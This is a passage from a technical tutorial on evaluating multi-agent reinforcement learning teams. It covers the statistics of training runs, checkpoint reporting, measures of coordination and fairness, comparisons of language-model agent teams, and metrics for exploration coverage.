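Patterson and colleagues compare a learning method to a subspecies of rat and each trained agent to one rat. Timing one rat in a maze a thousand times gives a precise result for that rat but very little information about the subspecies. Likewise, running many episodes can support a claim about one trained team, but a claim about the method that trained it needs many training runs.

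If each of $R$ runs contributes $E$ test episodes, the variance of the overall mean is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar G) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{R} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{episode}}}{RE}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{run}}$ is the variance of the runs' true average returns, and $\sigma^2_{\text{episode}}$ is the typical variance between episodes of the same policy. More episodes shrink only the second term.

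Suppose two methods each have ten runs of 32 episodes. The all-or-nothing method produces five teams that always succeed and five that never do. The steady method produces ten teams that each succeed half the time.

| | All-or-nothing method | Steady method |
|---|---|---|
| Mean success rate | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 95% interval if all 320 episodes count as independent | ±0.05 | ±0.05 |
| 95% interval from the ten run scores | ±0.38 | about ±0.06 |
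| Runs with a success rate above 0.8 | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Treating the episodes as independent makes the all-or-nothing method's result look about seven times more certain than it is. Which method is better depends on how many teams the user can train. A user who can train ten teams, test them and keep a good one should prefer the all-or-nothing method, but with only one training run, that method has an even chance of producing a useless team.

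Multi-agent training is especially prone to such splits. In *An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi (2026) note that runs diverge even with identical network architecture and settings. They model the agents' learning processes as coupled, so a chance event early in one agent's training can change what its teammates learn.

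The number of runs needed depends on how much their results vary. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, the 95% interval was about ±90% of the mean with two runs, ±40% with three and ±22% with five, and it narrowed slowly after that. Three runs can also give false confidence. On two of the eight tasks, the interval from three runs was narrower than the interval from 20, because the first few runs happened to give similar results.

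Small samples are a problem partly because the usual confidence interval uses a multiplier that is too small for them. *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) gives the common formula, the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations divided by $\sqrt{n}$, but 1.96 is right only for large samples. Patterson and colleagues list the correct multipliers for small samples with roughly bell-shaped scores, which are 2.262 for ten runs and 4.303 for three. An interval from three runs that uses 1.96 is less than half as wide as it should be.

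Detecting rare failures takes even more runs. Patterson and colleagues describe a task on which about 5% of runs of DQN, a single-agent Q-learning method, ended very badly. A set of ten runs will include no such failure about 60% of the time. When that happens, the evaluator will overestimate the mean and underestimate the spread. Patterson and colleagues found 20 to 30 runs sufficient in their example, but at a 5% failure rate, 20 runs would still include no failures about 36% of the time. An evaluator needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

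It is therefore much harder to show that two methods tie than that two policies do. If the runs' success rates have a standard deviation of 0.1, an equivalence test with a margin of 0.02 needs at least 135 training runs per method. Gorsane and colleagues recommend ten runs by default, but ten runs could establish a tie only within a margin of about 0.08. Most evaluators should therefore match individual trained policies and limit their claims to those policies.

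### Bootstrap intervals, performance profiles and the interquartile mean

Agarwal and colleagues propose three tools for experiments with few runs, and many MARL papers now use them. The tools work well for comparing methods over many tasks but need some care when scores fall into two groups.

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. From ten run scores, the evaluator draws ten at random with replacement, computes their mean, and repeats this perhaps 10,000 times. The middle 95% of those means is the 95% confidence interval. With several tasks, the stratified bootstrap resamples runs separately within each task. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) is a good example to follow, with 50 training runs per method and 50,000 resamples.

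For the all-or-nothing method, the bootstrap interval runs from 0.2 to 0.8. But if all ten runs had succeeded, every redraw would average 1, so the interval would have no width. The Wilson interval for ten successes out of ten shows that up to 28% of new runs might still fail. Agarwal and colleagues also found that bootstrap intervals from three runs are too narrow.

A performance profile shows the share of runs that score above each possible threshold $\tau$:

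$$\hat F(\tau) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}[y_k > \tau]$$

Here $y_k$ is the score of run $k$, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The profile of the all-or-nothing method stays at 0.5 for every threshold from 0 to just below 1. The profile of the steady method stays near 1 until the threshold approaches 0.5 and then drops to 0. The two curves make the difference in behavior visible even though the means are equal.

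The interquartile mean (IQM), the mean of the middle half of the scores, resists outliers. Agarwal and colleagues show that it needs far fewer runs than the median for a similarly narrow interval. On a benchmark of 26 Atari games, they found that medians needed 50 to 100 runs.

With sparse rewards, however, the outliers may be the failures that matter. Suppose seven of ten runs succeed every time and three never do. The mean is 0.7. To compute the IQM, the evaluator removes a quarter of the runs from each end, which is two whole runs after rounding down. That leaves one failure and five successes, so the IQM is 5/6, or about 0.83. With eight successes and two failures, both failures disappear and the IQM is a perfect 1. (Software that trims fractions of runs would give 0.9 for seven successes and still 1 for eight.)

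Patterson and colleagues make the same objection. Some of their DQN agents got permanently stuck in a corner and others learned to jump off a cliff in every episode. Removing those agents would hide a real weakness of the method. They consider the IQM most useful across many tasks, where it limits the influence of trivial or nearly impossible games, and report that its designers intended it for that purpose.

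Trimming also reduces the reported spread. *FARL* gives two summaries of the same six runs of a simulated four-legged robot. With all six runs, the average distance travelled is 142.85 ± 10.91. Without the best and worst runs, and with a slightly different formula for the standard deviation, it is 144.23 ± 4.65. The average barely changes, but the spread falls by more than half, which makes the method look more consistent.

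### Reporting the best run or the best checkpoint

Training programs save copies of the policy, called checkpoints, as they run. Reporting only the best checkpoint's score tends to overstate performance, because the highest score is partly luck. If a team's true success rate is 0.5 throughout training and the evaluator tests 41 checkpoints on 32 new episodes each, the best checkpoint will score about 0.69 on average.

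Scoring two methods differently can reverse a comparison. Agarwal and colleagues studied CURL and DER, two methods for learning Atari games from little experience. The published results for CURL used the maximum over evaluations, while those for DER used performance at the end of training. When Agarwal and colleagues also scored DER by its maximum, it scored far higher than CURL. Their experiments strongly support DER as the better method.

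Chen, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *MIR*, report the "highest average reward" that each method obtained across runs. This could mean the average of the best run or the peak of an average over runs, and the table doesn't give a spread or the number of runs. The reward also combines success and speed. A team that finishes at step $t$ of a possible $T$ receives $2 - t/T$, so each success is worth between 1 and 2. On one map, adding the paper's exploration bonus to an existing method raised the score from 0.94 to 1.26. A score of 0.94 is possible with any success rate from 0.47 to 0.94, and 1.26 with any from 0.63 to 1. Because these ranges overlap, the team with the bonus may have succeeded more often or only finished faster.

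Zhao and colleagues avoid much of this confusion by publishing two tables. One averages the return over all 41 evaluations during training, and the other gives the peak of the average curve across five runs. On a small foraging grid, their method beats QMIX by 0.71 to 0.49 on the first measure but only by 0.99 to 0.94 on the second, so most of its advantage there comes from faster learning. On a larger grid, it leads by 0.93 to 0.51 even at the peak. The larger-grid result would matter much more to someone choosing between fully trained teams.

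Using the best checkpoint is reasonable, since people usually deploy it. Gorsane and colleagues recommend choosing it during training and then testing it again on 320 episodes. If those episodes are new, luck in choosing the checkpoint no longer inflates the score, but luck in choosing the run still can. With the all-or-nothing method, the chance that at least one of ten runs succeeds is 99.9%, so the best run nearly always looks perfect. A best-run score is useful to someone who will also train ten teams and keep one, if the report states how many runs it took.

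The alternative is to fix the evaluation period in advance. *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) averages each run's return over the last 25 of 100 training epochs. Averaging is sensible when performance fluctuates, as it did in *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning*, where the returns of typical DQN runs still had standard deviations of 5 to 21 points over their last 20 checkpoints, compared with at most 0.6 for the paper's own method. But an average over checkpoints isn't the return of any single policy that someone could deploy. For behavioural tests, the evaluator should choose one checkpoint per run by a fixed rule and use it throughout, especially since robustness can keep changing after the return has levelled off.

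### The minimum report

A comparison of supposedly tied teams should include at least the following:

- **Every run's score**, with the number of test episodes and the rule for choosing the checkpoint.
- **Success by layout**, with the number of episodes in each. If the teams trained on some of the layouts, their results on new ones belong in a separate column.
- **Time to success**, counting only successful episodes, because a time limit would otherwise mix slow successes with failures.
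- **The margin**, when and why the evaluator chose it, and the 90% interval for the difference in return.

The number of layouts limits how finely an evaluator can split the results. In the two-robot building, 32 episodes spread over 20 cells average fewer than two per cell. The 3,400 episodes needed to test for a tie provide 170 per cell, enough to estimate each success rate to within about 0.08. Large failures show up in far fewer episodes. If the evaluator puts the key in each wing 16 times, Team B will succeed in all 16 episodes on the left and none on the right.

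## Measuring how the team divides and coordinates its work

When two policies tie on average reward, the easiest next step is to count what the agents did in the recorded episodes. In the two-robot building, an evaluator could count how often both robots search the same wing, or measure how long one waits at the door for the other. This needs no further training or testing, as long as the log includes every agent's position and action.

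Cardei and colleagues sort the possible counts into four dimensions. Interference covers agents that obstruct each other or duplicate each other's work. Joint task completion covers shared work that succeeds. Participation covers how the agents divide the useful work, and efficiency covers what that work costs in waiting and wasted actions. Each environment needs its own counts:

| Dimension | STAT (task allocation) | Level-Based Foraging | Robotic Warehouse |
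|---|---|---|---|
| Interference | Several agents choosing the same task | Failed attempts to pick up food | Blocked forward moves |
| Joint task completion | Tasks finished per step | Food collected per step | Deliveries per step |
| Participation | Number of different tasks assigned at once | Each agent's share of successful pickups | Spread of deliveries across robots |
| Efficiency | Agents forced to idle | Steps lost after enough agents are in place | Steps per delivery, share of actions that do nothing |

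### Four agents choosing tasks

Cardei and colleagues built STAT, the Spatial Task Allocation Testbed, to make clashes between agents easy to see. Tasks are scattered over a map. A free agent must choose an available task, travel to it and work there for a fixed number of steps before it can choose again. If several agents choose the same task in the same step, the nearest one gets it and the others stand idle for that step.

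Let $n_t$ be the number of agents choosing at step $t$, and $n_t(j)$ the number that choose task $j$. The counts for that step are

$$K_t = \sum_j \mathbb{1}[n_t(j) > 1], \qquad D_t = \sum_j \mathbb{1}[n_t(j) \geq 1], \qquad F_t = n_t - D_t$$

$K_t$ is the number of assignment conflicts, meaning tasks that more than one agent chose. $D_t$ is the assignment diversity, the number of different tasks that the agents end up with. $F_t$ is the number of agents forced to idle. Suppose four agents choose among six tasks:

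| Tasks chosen by the four agents | Conflicts | Diversity | Forced idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 1, 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The worst choice, in the last row, produces only one conflict because conflicts are counted per task, not per agent. Forced idling better indicates how much work the team loses.

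Throughput is the number of tasks finished divided by the number of steps, calculated over a whole episode. A team that finishes all six tasks in 24 steps has a throughput of 0.25 tasks per step.

An evaluator who reports forced idling and throughput can leave out diversity, because it adds little information to them. At any one step, diversity is the number of choosing agents minus the number forced to idle. Over an episode, each assignment leads to one finished task, so total diversity equals the number of tasks finished. In the study's tables, diversity per agent is within 2% of throughput divided by the number of agents for every method and configuration.

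### Close returns, different behaviour

The STAT experiments cover nine configurations, with three to nine agents, six to 100 tasks and maps from 5×3 to 50×30. Cardei and colleagues trained up to nine methods on each configuration, with five seeds per method, and compared every pair of methods within a configuration. Of the 276 pairs, 121 had mean returns within 1% of each other. Among those 121, 38 (31%) differed at least twofold in forced idling and 31 (26%) in conflicts. Nine pairs differed at least fivefold in one or the other.

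STAT's agents see the whole map and receive a small penalty at every step, so average return is less likely to mislead there than in Level-Based Foraging. In that environment, with two agents and a full view, MAPPO had a return of 0.984 and IQL 0.994, but 53% of MAPPO's attempts to pick up food failed, compared with 19% of IQL's. When the agents could see only part of the grid, the returns were 0.981 and 0.990, and the failure rates were 51% and 24%.

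A failed pickup isn't necessarily a mistake, though. In the full-view setting, only 3.4% of MAPPO's attempts failed because an agent standing next to the food didn't join in. Nearly all the other failures came when the agents beside the food were too weak to lift it even together, so an agent may have kept trying while it waited for its partner, which may do no harm.

IQL did finish sooner. Its throughput was 16% higher, or roughly 10.3 steps to collect two pieces of food instead of 11.8. Only about a quarter of that difference arose after both agents were in place, so most of it probably came from how they travelled and met. The return did not show this difference in speed, but the failed pickups may not have caused it.

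Cardei and colleagues tested whether the STAT teams had conflicts only because nothing in the reward discouraged them. They retrained three methods with five agents and 12 tasks, adding a penalty of 1 for each agent that lost a conflict. Conflicts fell by 22.4% for FDQN (a centralised version of DQN that breaks the joint action into parts), 11.7% for QMIX and 3.8% for IQL. Return, measured without the penalty, changed by less than 0.4% for every method. IQL's conflict rate was still about three times FDQN's, so the missing penalty explains only part of the difference between the methods.

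This result could also mean that conflicts did the team little harm, since removing a fifth of them barely improved its performance.

### When low interference means that nothing is happening

The warehouse results show that a diagnostic can badly mislead an evaluator who reads it alone. In the study's larger warehouse, with four robots, those trained with MAPPO made only 0.120 deliveries per episode, against 2.708 for those trained with IPPO. Yet obstructions blocked only 0.16% of the MAPPO robots' forward moves, against 2.27% for IPPO. The MAPPO robots rarely got in each other's way because they were hardly doing the job, so their lower obstruction rate is not evidence of better coordination.

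Two other measures also made MAPPO look better than IPPO, although its robots delivered less. The average steps per delivery was 42 for MAPPO and 132 for IPPO, but the software records a zero for any episode without deliveries, which lowers the average. Dividing the 500 steps of an episode by the average number of deliveries gives about 4,200 for MAPPO and 185 for IPPO. The measure of how unevenly the robots share deliveries is also set to zero when there are none, so MAPPO's robots appeared to share the work more evenly. An evaluator should record both values as undefined for episodes without deliveries.

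The results vary widely between training runs (IPPO's 95% interval is ±1.89 around its 2.71 deliveries), but the lesson doesn't depend on the exact numbers. In a similar case from foraging, with three agents and a full view, QMIX had the lowest rate of failed pickups and the shortest delays, but it collected only 0.16 pieces of food per episode, while MAPPO and IPPO each collected nearly three.

An evaluator should therefore divide each diagnostic by the number of opportunities for the behaviour, and read it together with task completion. Conflicts should be divided by decision steps, failed pickups by attempted pickups, and blocked moves by attempted moves. In STAT, going from 25 to 100 tasks on the largest map generally raised the total number of conflicts, but MAPPO's conflicts per decision step fell from 0.089 to 0.029. Task completion is still needed because the warehouse figures for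 blocked moves were already divided by attempted moves, and the problem was visible only in the number of deliveries.

Team size needs a further correction, because larger teams clash more even if everyone chooses at random. If $n$ agents each pick one of $m$ tasks independently and with equal probability, the expected number forced to idle is

$$\mathbb{E}[F] = n - m\left[1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right)^n\right]$$

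For 25 tasks, this is 0.38 with five agents and 1.31 with nine. A team that grows from five to nine agents could therefore see its idling more than triple without getting any worse at coordinating. (Tessera and colleagues make a comparable correction for information-based measures, by shuffling each agent's actions within an episode.)

### Does a twofold gap matter?

Ratios between STAT's headline counts can make small differences look large. With 100 tasks, 0.017 agents per decision step were forced to idle under MAA2C (an actor-critic method like MAPPO, but without its limit on policy changes), compared with 0.154 under IQL, a ninefold gap. But every decision step assigns at least one task, so an episode has at most 100 of them, and IQL's team loses at most about 15 agent-steps. Five agents working for about 500 steps have some 2,500 agent-steps between them, so the gap amounts to at most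 about half a percent of the team's time. IQL's return was slightly higher despite the extra idling.

A smaller idling ratio can matter more than a larger one. In the smallest configuration, MAA2C's idling was less than six times IPPO's, and their returns were 213.8 and 214.9, respectively. But MAA2C needed about 12.6 steps to finish the six tasks, 6% more than IPPO's roughly 11.9. This delay barely affects the return because an agent loses 1 point for a wasted step but earns about 30 or more for finishing a task early in the episode.

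The comparisons also aren't independent. One unusual method appears in up to eight pairs per configuration, and in the smallest configuration, nine of the ten pairs with a twofold gap in conflicts per decision step include MAA2C or FDQN. The published averages for MAPPO and IPPO are identical in seven of the nine configurations, perhaps because both methods' critics receive the same input when every agent sees everything. In those seven configurations, the MAPPO-IPPO pair is a guaranteed tie, and every comparison between their shared result and another method is counted twice.

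A recount from the published tables, using rates per decision step and including each duplicated method once, leaves 98 close pairs. Of these, 28 (29%) differ at least twofold in idling and 23 (23%) in conflicts. So the duplicates don't account for the finding, although the number of independent examples is much smaller than 121.

Sampling error is a bigger concern because, with 100 tasks, the 95% intervals for return are roughly ±2% to ±4%, much wider than the 1% that defines a close pair. Some of the behavioural gaps are just as uncertain. In the smallest configuration, DQN had 0.093 conflicts per decision step and IPPO had 0.040, which counts as a twofold gap, but the difference was not significant in the study's own test.

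It is easiest to show that a gap matters when the return leaves out a cost, such as battery charge or wear on the robots. The owner can then price each wasted step and compare the totals.

To test whether a gap in clash counts reflects a real weakness, an evaluator could take pairs of policies that pass an equivalence test and run both under a rule that makes the loser of a clash idle for ten steps instead of one. If the policy that clashed more under the original rule usually loses more return, the gap does reflect a real weakness. Ideally, each pair would come from different training runs of the same method, because two methods differ in many ways besides their conflict rates. Cardei and colleagues don't report such a test, and they caution that most of their comparisons are observational.

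### Finding the agent that does nothing

Team totals can hide a teammate that contributes nothing. For the three-agent foraging tasks, Cardei and colleagues measure participation balance. If $p_i$ is agent $i$'s share of successful pickups and $N$ is the number of agents,

$$B = \frac{-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i}{\ln N}$$

$B$ is 1 when all the agents take part equally and 0 when one agent does everything. Values in between are harder to interpret. If two agents split the work equally and the third does nothing, $B$ is $\ln 2 / \ln 3$, or about 0.63, which could be mistaken for moderately good teamwork. I would also report the smallest share, since a value of zero clearly shows that at least one agent did nothing.

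Being present at a pickup doesn't establish that an agent was needed. Mahjoub, de Kock and colleagues (2023), in *Efficiently Quantifying Individual Agent Importance in Cooperative MARL*, estimate each agent's contribution by asking how much reward the team would have received if that agent had done nothing for one step:

$$I_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(r^t - r^t_{-i}\right)$$

Here $r^t$ is the team's reward at step $t$, $r^t_{-i}$ is the reward when agent $i$'s action is replaced by "do nothing", and $T$ is the number of evaluation steps. Unlike the other measures in this section, this measure can't be calculated from a log, because it needs a copy of the simulator for each agent.

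The usual alternative is the Shapley value, which averages an agent's contribution over every possible subset of its teammates. The number of subsets grows exponentially with the number of agents, and calculating the value for a single step with 20 agents took about two hours. Agent importance takes far less computation, and it correlated strongly with both the Shapley value and the agents' individual rewards in foraging and warehouse tasks. When Mahjoub and colleagues fixed three foragers' levels at 1, 2 and 3, agent importance ranked their contributions in the right order.

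With a sparse reward, however, agent importance can badly misjudge who contributed. Suppose one robot reaches the door early and waits, and the other arrives later with the key. Replacing the late robot's final move with "do nothing" removes the reward at that step, so the late robot gets full credit. The waiting robot gets none, because replacing its action at that step changes nothing, even though the team can't succeed without it. The earlier searching also gets no credit. The measure works best when an agent's action affects the reward immediately, as in a joint pickup.

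Mahjoub and colleagues found that when each agent had its own network instead of sharing one, a few agents dominated the foraging under IQL and VDN, and the teams performed worse, though this comparison used one seed. Equal contribution isn't always desirable, either. In one StarCraft scenario, the best strategy requires some soldiers to die early, after which they can't contribute.

Counting how often an agent uses each action is even simpler. Khlifi, Singh and colleagues (2023) found in *On Diagnostics for Understanding Agent Training Behaviour in Cooperative MARL* that successful warehouse policies trained with MAPPO and MAA2C relied heavily on the "do nothing" action, and suggested that Q-learning methods failed partly because they hadn't learned to use it. But in Cardei and colleagues' experiments, IPPO's robots almost never used that action and made 18.5 deliveries per episode in a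 small warehouse with four robots, compared with 4.7 for MAPPO's. Inaction can be sensible waiting or failure, and an evaluator can't tell which from the frequency alone.

(Khlifi and colleagues put the raw counts through a softmax function, which greatly exaggerates differences. An agent that uses one action 12 times and another 10 times would get scores of 88% and 12%. Plain percentages are better.)

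### Who does what

Two agents may contribute equally by doing the same job or different jobs. *Policy Diagnosis via Measuring Role Diversity in Cooperative Multi-agent RL* (Hu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) proposes three ways to measure how much agents' roles differ.

The action-based measure averages each agent's action probabilities over a window of time, then compares the averages for two agents. If $\pi_i^t$ is agent $i$'s distribution over actions at step $t$, and the window extends $w$ steps either side of step $T$,

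$$r_i = \frac{1}{2w+1}\sum_{t=T-w}^{T+w}\pi_i^t, \qquad d_{ij} = \mathrm{KL}(r_i \,\|\, r_j) + \mathrm{KL}(r_j \,\|\, r_i)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. If one robot moves left 80% of the time and right 20%, and the other does the reverse, $d_{ij}$ is 1.66. If both robots have the same probabilities, $d_{ij}$ is 0.

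The distance depends heavily on the window over which it is measured. In Team A, one robot walks to the end of the left wing and back while the other does the same on the right. Over the whole search, each robot moves left and right equally often, so the distance is 0 even though they divide the work perfectly. A window covering only the outward journey would give a large distance.

The trajectory-based measure avoids this problem by comparing how much the agents' fields of view overlap. Team A's robots, in separate wings, would have almost no overlap, while Team B's would often have a lot. Hu and colleagues use the overlap percentage as the "distance", so a low distance means the agents are seeing different things. It measures where the agents are at the same moment, not how much of the building they cover over time.

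The contribution-based measure compares the agents' learned value estimates. It is less useful for comparing finished teams, because the estimates depend on the training method and may be wrong.

Hu and colleagues intend role diversity mainly as a guide to training. They found that agents with very different action patterns tend to do better with separate networks. A higher role diversity score doesn't mean a better team, because the task determines how differently agents should act. Two robots should probably behave alike if both need to carry shelves, but not if they need to search different wings.

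### The lowest agent return

When agents have their own rewards, the simplest way to check for a disadvantaged teammate is to compute each agent's average return and look at the lowest. This isn't possible in a Dec-POMDP, where all agents share a single reward. However, the foraging and warehouse simulators produce individual rewards before researchers add them together, and in mixed-motive games each agent has its own reward.

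*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* gives an example from Clean Up, in which agents earn a point for each apple they eat. Apples stop growing if the river gets too dirty, but cleaning it earns nothing. The most productive teams of five collected 1,530 apples between them, but their poorest agent earned nothing and the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning. Another method produced about 12% fewer apples, but each agent got about a fifth of the apples and did about a fifth of the cleaning. The count of cleaned river tiles in *SocialJax* would show this difference only if the evaluator split it by agent.

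The paper also reports Nash welfare, which combines production and fairness. For returns $G_i$ that aren't negative, it is

$$W = \exp\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln(1+G_i)\right) - 1$$

Nash welfare, $W$, equals the agents' return when they all have the same return, and it drops sharply if any agent gets close to nothing. The most productive teams averaged about 300 apples per agent but had a Nash welfare of only 70. The fairer teams had a Nash welfare of 270 but collected 12% fewer apples. The owner has to decide which is preferable, and the total return alone would not have shown this tradeoff.

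Both measures should use each agent's return averaged over many episodes. Otherwise a team whose members take turns at the unpleasant job would look as unfair as one that always gives it to the same agent.

### Teams of language models

Success rate has the same limit for teams of language-model agents. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, points out that benchmarks scoring only success can't distinguish better coordination from running more sub-agents in parallel. Zhang recommends also reporting the share of sub-agents' actions that are relevant to the task, and how much faster the team is than a serial baseline.

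This confusion is common. In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) examined 123 comparisons in which a multi-agent system beat a single answer from one model. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared when the system was compared with several sampled answers instead. In one set of experiments, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, a debate between five agents 71.5%, and a majority vote among five independent answers, with no discussion, 74.7%. The debate's advantage over a single answer therefore doesn't show that discussion helped.

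Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave single agents and teams the same reasoning budget on questions that require linking several facts. The single agent did as well as the best team or better at every budget except the smallest. But in these tests a single agent could see the whole question, and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that communication can't add information when no agent has relevant evidence that the others lack. The results are therefore weak evidence about teams like the two robots, whose members see different parts of the building.

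## Measuring how the team explores

Clashes and idle agents show how a team handles work it has already found. When reward is sparse and much of the world is hidden, finding work can be harder than handling it, so an evaluator also needs to know where the agents look.

### Exploring in training and searching afterwards

Researchers use "exploration" to mean trying new behaviour during training so that the learning method encounters the rare reward. They also use it to mean a finished policy's search for something hidden, such as the key. Team B's robots may have wandered through the whole building early in training and still never enter the right wing after training.

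Someone who plans to train more teams needs figures from training episodes, which show whether a method finds the reward and how soon. The policy is still changing during those episodes, so to learn where a finished team searches, as anyone about to deploy it needs to, the evaluator has to freeze the policy and run new episodes.

The two can differ a lot. Pratticò, Novelli and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization*, trained single agents to explore simulated rooms and corridors with no task reward. With several established methods, the stored training data covered many regions, but 50 trajectories from one saved policy often stayed in one region. These methods pay the agent for novelty, which wears off, so the policy moves on and may forget how to reach the places it has left. Pratticò and colleagues' own method, ROVER,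 aims for a final policy that still covers everything. Its finished policy needed about a tenth as many samples to cover the environment as exploring from scratch had taken. (These agents could see the full state, so the experiment leaves out the difficulty of searching with a partial view.)

### Coverage, overlap and entropy

Let $C_i$ be the set of states that agent $i$ visits in an episode, $M$ the number of reachable states and $N$ the number of agents.

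- Individual coverage is $|C_i|/M$, the share of the reachable states that one agent visits.
- Team coverage is $|C_1 \cup \dots \cup C_N|/M$, the share that at least one agent visits.
- Overlap between two agents is $|C_i \cap C_j| \,/\, |C_i \cup C_j|$. It is 0 if they have no state in common and 1 if they visit exactly the same ones.
- Visitation entropy is $H(d_i) = -\sum_s d_i(s)\log_2 d_i(s)$, where $d_i(s)$ is the share of its time that agent $i$ spends in state $s$. An agent that divides its time equally among $k$ states has an entropy of $\log_2 k$ bits.
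- Policy entropy applies the same formula to the probabilities of an agent's actions, averaged over steps. It measures how random the agent's choices are.
- Time to first reward is the number of training steps before a method first collects any reward.

Suppose the evaluator removes the key from the building, so that nothing ends the search early, and counts only the time the robots spend in the two wings. Each robot divides its time there equally among the cells it searches. Team C's robots go to separate wings but search only five cells each.

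| | Team A | Team B | Team C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average return (with the key) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cells searched by each robot | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Cells searched by the team | 20 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Overlap | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Entropy of each robot | 3.32 bits | 3.32 bits | 2.32 bits |
| Pooled entropy | 4.32 bits | 3.32 bits | 3.32 bits |

Teams A and B have the same individual scores, so averaging those scores can't distinguish them. Team coverage can, but it can't distinguish Team B, whose robots duplicate each other's search, from Team C, whose robots each stop halfway. Distinguishing B from C also requires the overlap or the individual scores.

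Pooled entropy uses $\bar d$, the average of the agents' distributions. It splits exactly into two parts:

$$H(\bar d) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H(d_i) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{KL}(d_i \,\|\, \bar d)$$

The first part is the average individual entropy. The second measures how differently the agents distribute their time, and ranges from 0, when they all distribute it the same way, to $\log_2 N$, when no two visit the same place. For two robots, the maximum is 1 bit, which Teams A and C reach, while Team B has 0.

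### Six routes through an orchard

*Learning Complementary Routes for Scouting Persimmon Orchards during Shoot Growth with CoverShare* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows the same pattern. Cao and colleagues simulated the roads of a 6.7-hectare orchard with 107 stretches of persimmon row to inspect, and trained six policies to explore from the same entrance. With 40 actions per route, the six policies together brought an average of 17.84 stretches into view. As a control, they ran one of the policies six times, averaging over the choice of policy, and those six runs together covered 8.28. Because the control averages over the same six policies, the average coverage of a single route is exactly the same in both cases, and the whole difference comes from how much the routes overlap.

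CoverShare encourages this during training by asking how many states the group would lose without each policy:

$$\ell_i = \left|\bigcup_{j} C_j\right| - \left|\bigcup_{j \neq i} C_j\right|$$

Policies with a higher $\ell_i$ receive a larger share of a fixed exploration bonus. An evaluator can also compute $\ell_i$ from a log. Each of Team A's robots scores 10, while each of Team B's scores 0 because its teammate searched the same cells. A zero therefore means that an agent is redundant given its teammates, so removing every agent that scores zero could leave nobody searching.

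In a map of rooms joined by narrow passages, this scheme raised the number of distinct states the policies reached from 12.86 to 14.04 and lowered the average overlap between policies from 0.445 to 0.423. When Cao and colleagues applied the same weights to the main training objective instead of the bonus, the policies reached 18.16 states and overlap fell to 0.352. These results cover eight training seeds.

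All 17.84 stretches in the orchard total come from zones D, B and A, so the policies saw essentially nothing in zones C and E. The total alone doesn't show this gap, so coverage, like average return, should be split by region.

The measured advantage also depends on the length of the test. With 120 actions per route, the six policies covered 28.38 stretches and the control covered 24.96, so the advantage shrank from 9.56 to 3.42. Plotting coverage against time is safer than reporting it at one arbitrary cutoff.

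Cao and colleagues trained without a task reward, so their coverage results can't be compared with return. Their policies also ran in separate copies of the environment, where they couldn't see or obstruct each other. The experiment is good evidence about how to measure joint coverage, but much weaker evidence about teams that share an environment.

### Do return and coverage agree?

Three experiments with a task reward allow at least a rough comparison. All three use intrinsic rewards, extra rewards the learning method gives for novelty or variety, regardless of the task.

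Aydeniz, Loftin and Tumer (2026), in *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration*, trained teams of rovers that score only when enough of them observe the same point of interest at once. They compared a bonus for the variety of each rover's own observations with one that takes the teammates into account. Their bonus, CCL, starts from the score

$$\log p(o_t^i \mid o_t^{-i}) - \log p(o_{t-1}^i \mid o_t^{-i})$$

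Here $o_t^i$ is rover $i$'s current observation, $o_{t-1}^i$ is its previous one, and $o_t^{-i}$ is what its teammates observe now. The score is high when the new observation is more typical than the old one, given what the teammates see. But the published algorithm reverses the score's sign before applying the bonus, so in practice a rover gets a larger bonus for unusual observations, much as with an ordinary novelty bonus.

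Return and coverage agree when the rovers have a single distant point to find. Rovers trained on individual variety clustered in the same areas and failed, while those trained with CCL spread out and earned high rewards. The two measures agree less with two points and ten rovers, where rovers trained on a mixture of the two bonuses searched more narrowly than those trained with CCL alone but reached the maximum reward sooner. Aydeniz and colleagues ran ten seeds but show coverage only as heat maps, so readers can't tell how large the difference in coverage was.

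*PIMAEX* (Kölle, Tochtermann et al., 2025) introduces a game in which each of four agents owns a production line. An agent can consume an item for a reward of 1, or "explore", which gives no immediate reward but eventually raises production for everyone. Exploring is certain to succeed only if at least two agents do it at the same time. The agents exchange messages, and the paper tests several bonuses for influencing a teammate. The α bonus rewards any influence on what the teammate does. The β bonus also depends on the reward the teammate then gets, including the teammate's own reward for novelty.

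Agents with the α bonus covered the most within an episode, but agents with the β bonus earned the highest return. The α agents may have invested too much. The shared part of the state consists of the production level and the progress towards the next one, so covering more of it means investing more, and agents can't consume during a step they spend investing. I therefore don't take this result as evidence that coverage fails to predict skill.

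The β team also divided the work between agents 1 and 3, which did most of the exploring, and agents 2 and 4, which mainly consumed. An average over the four would hide this division. By the end of training, coverage of the shared state differed only slightly among the methods other than plain PPO. The differences were clearer within single evaluation episodes. The evaluation used 600 episodes per method but only three seeds.

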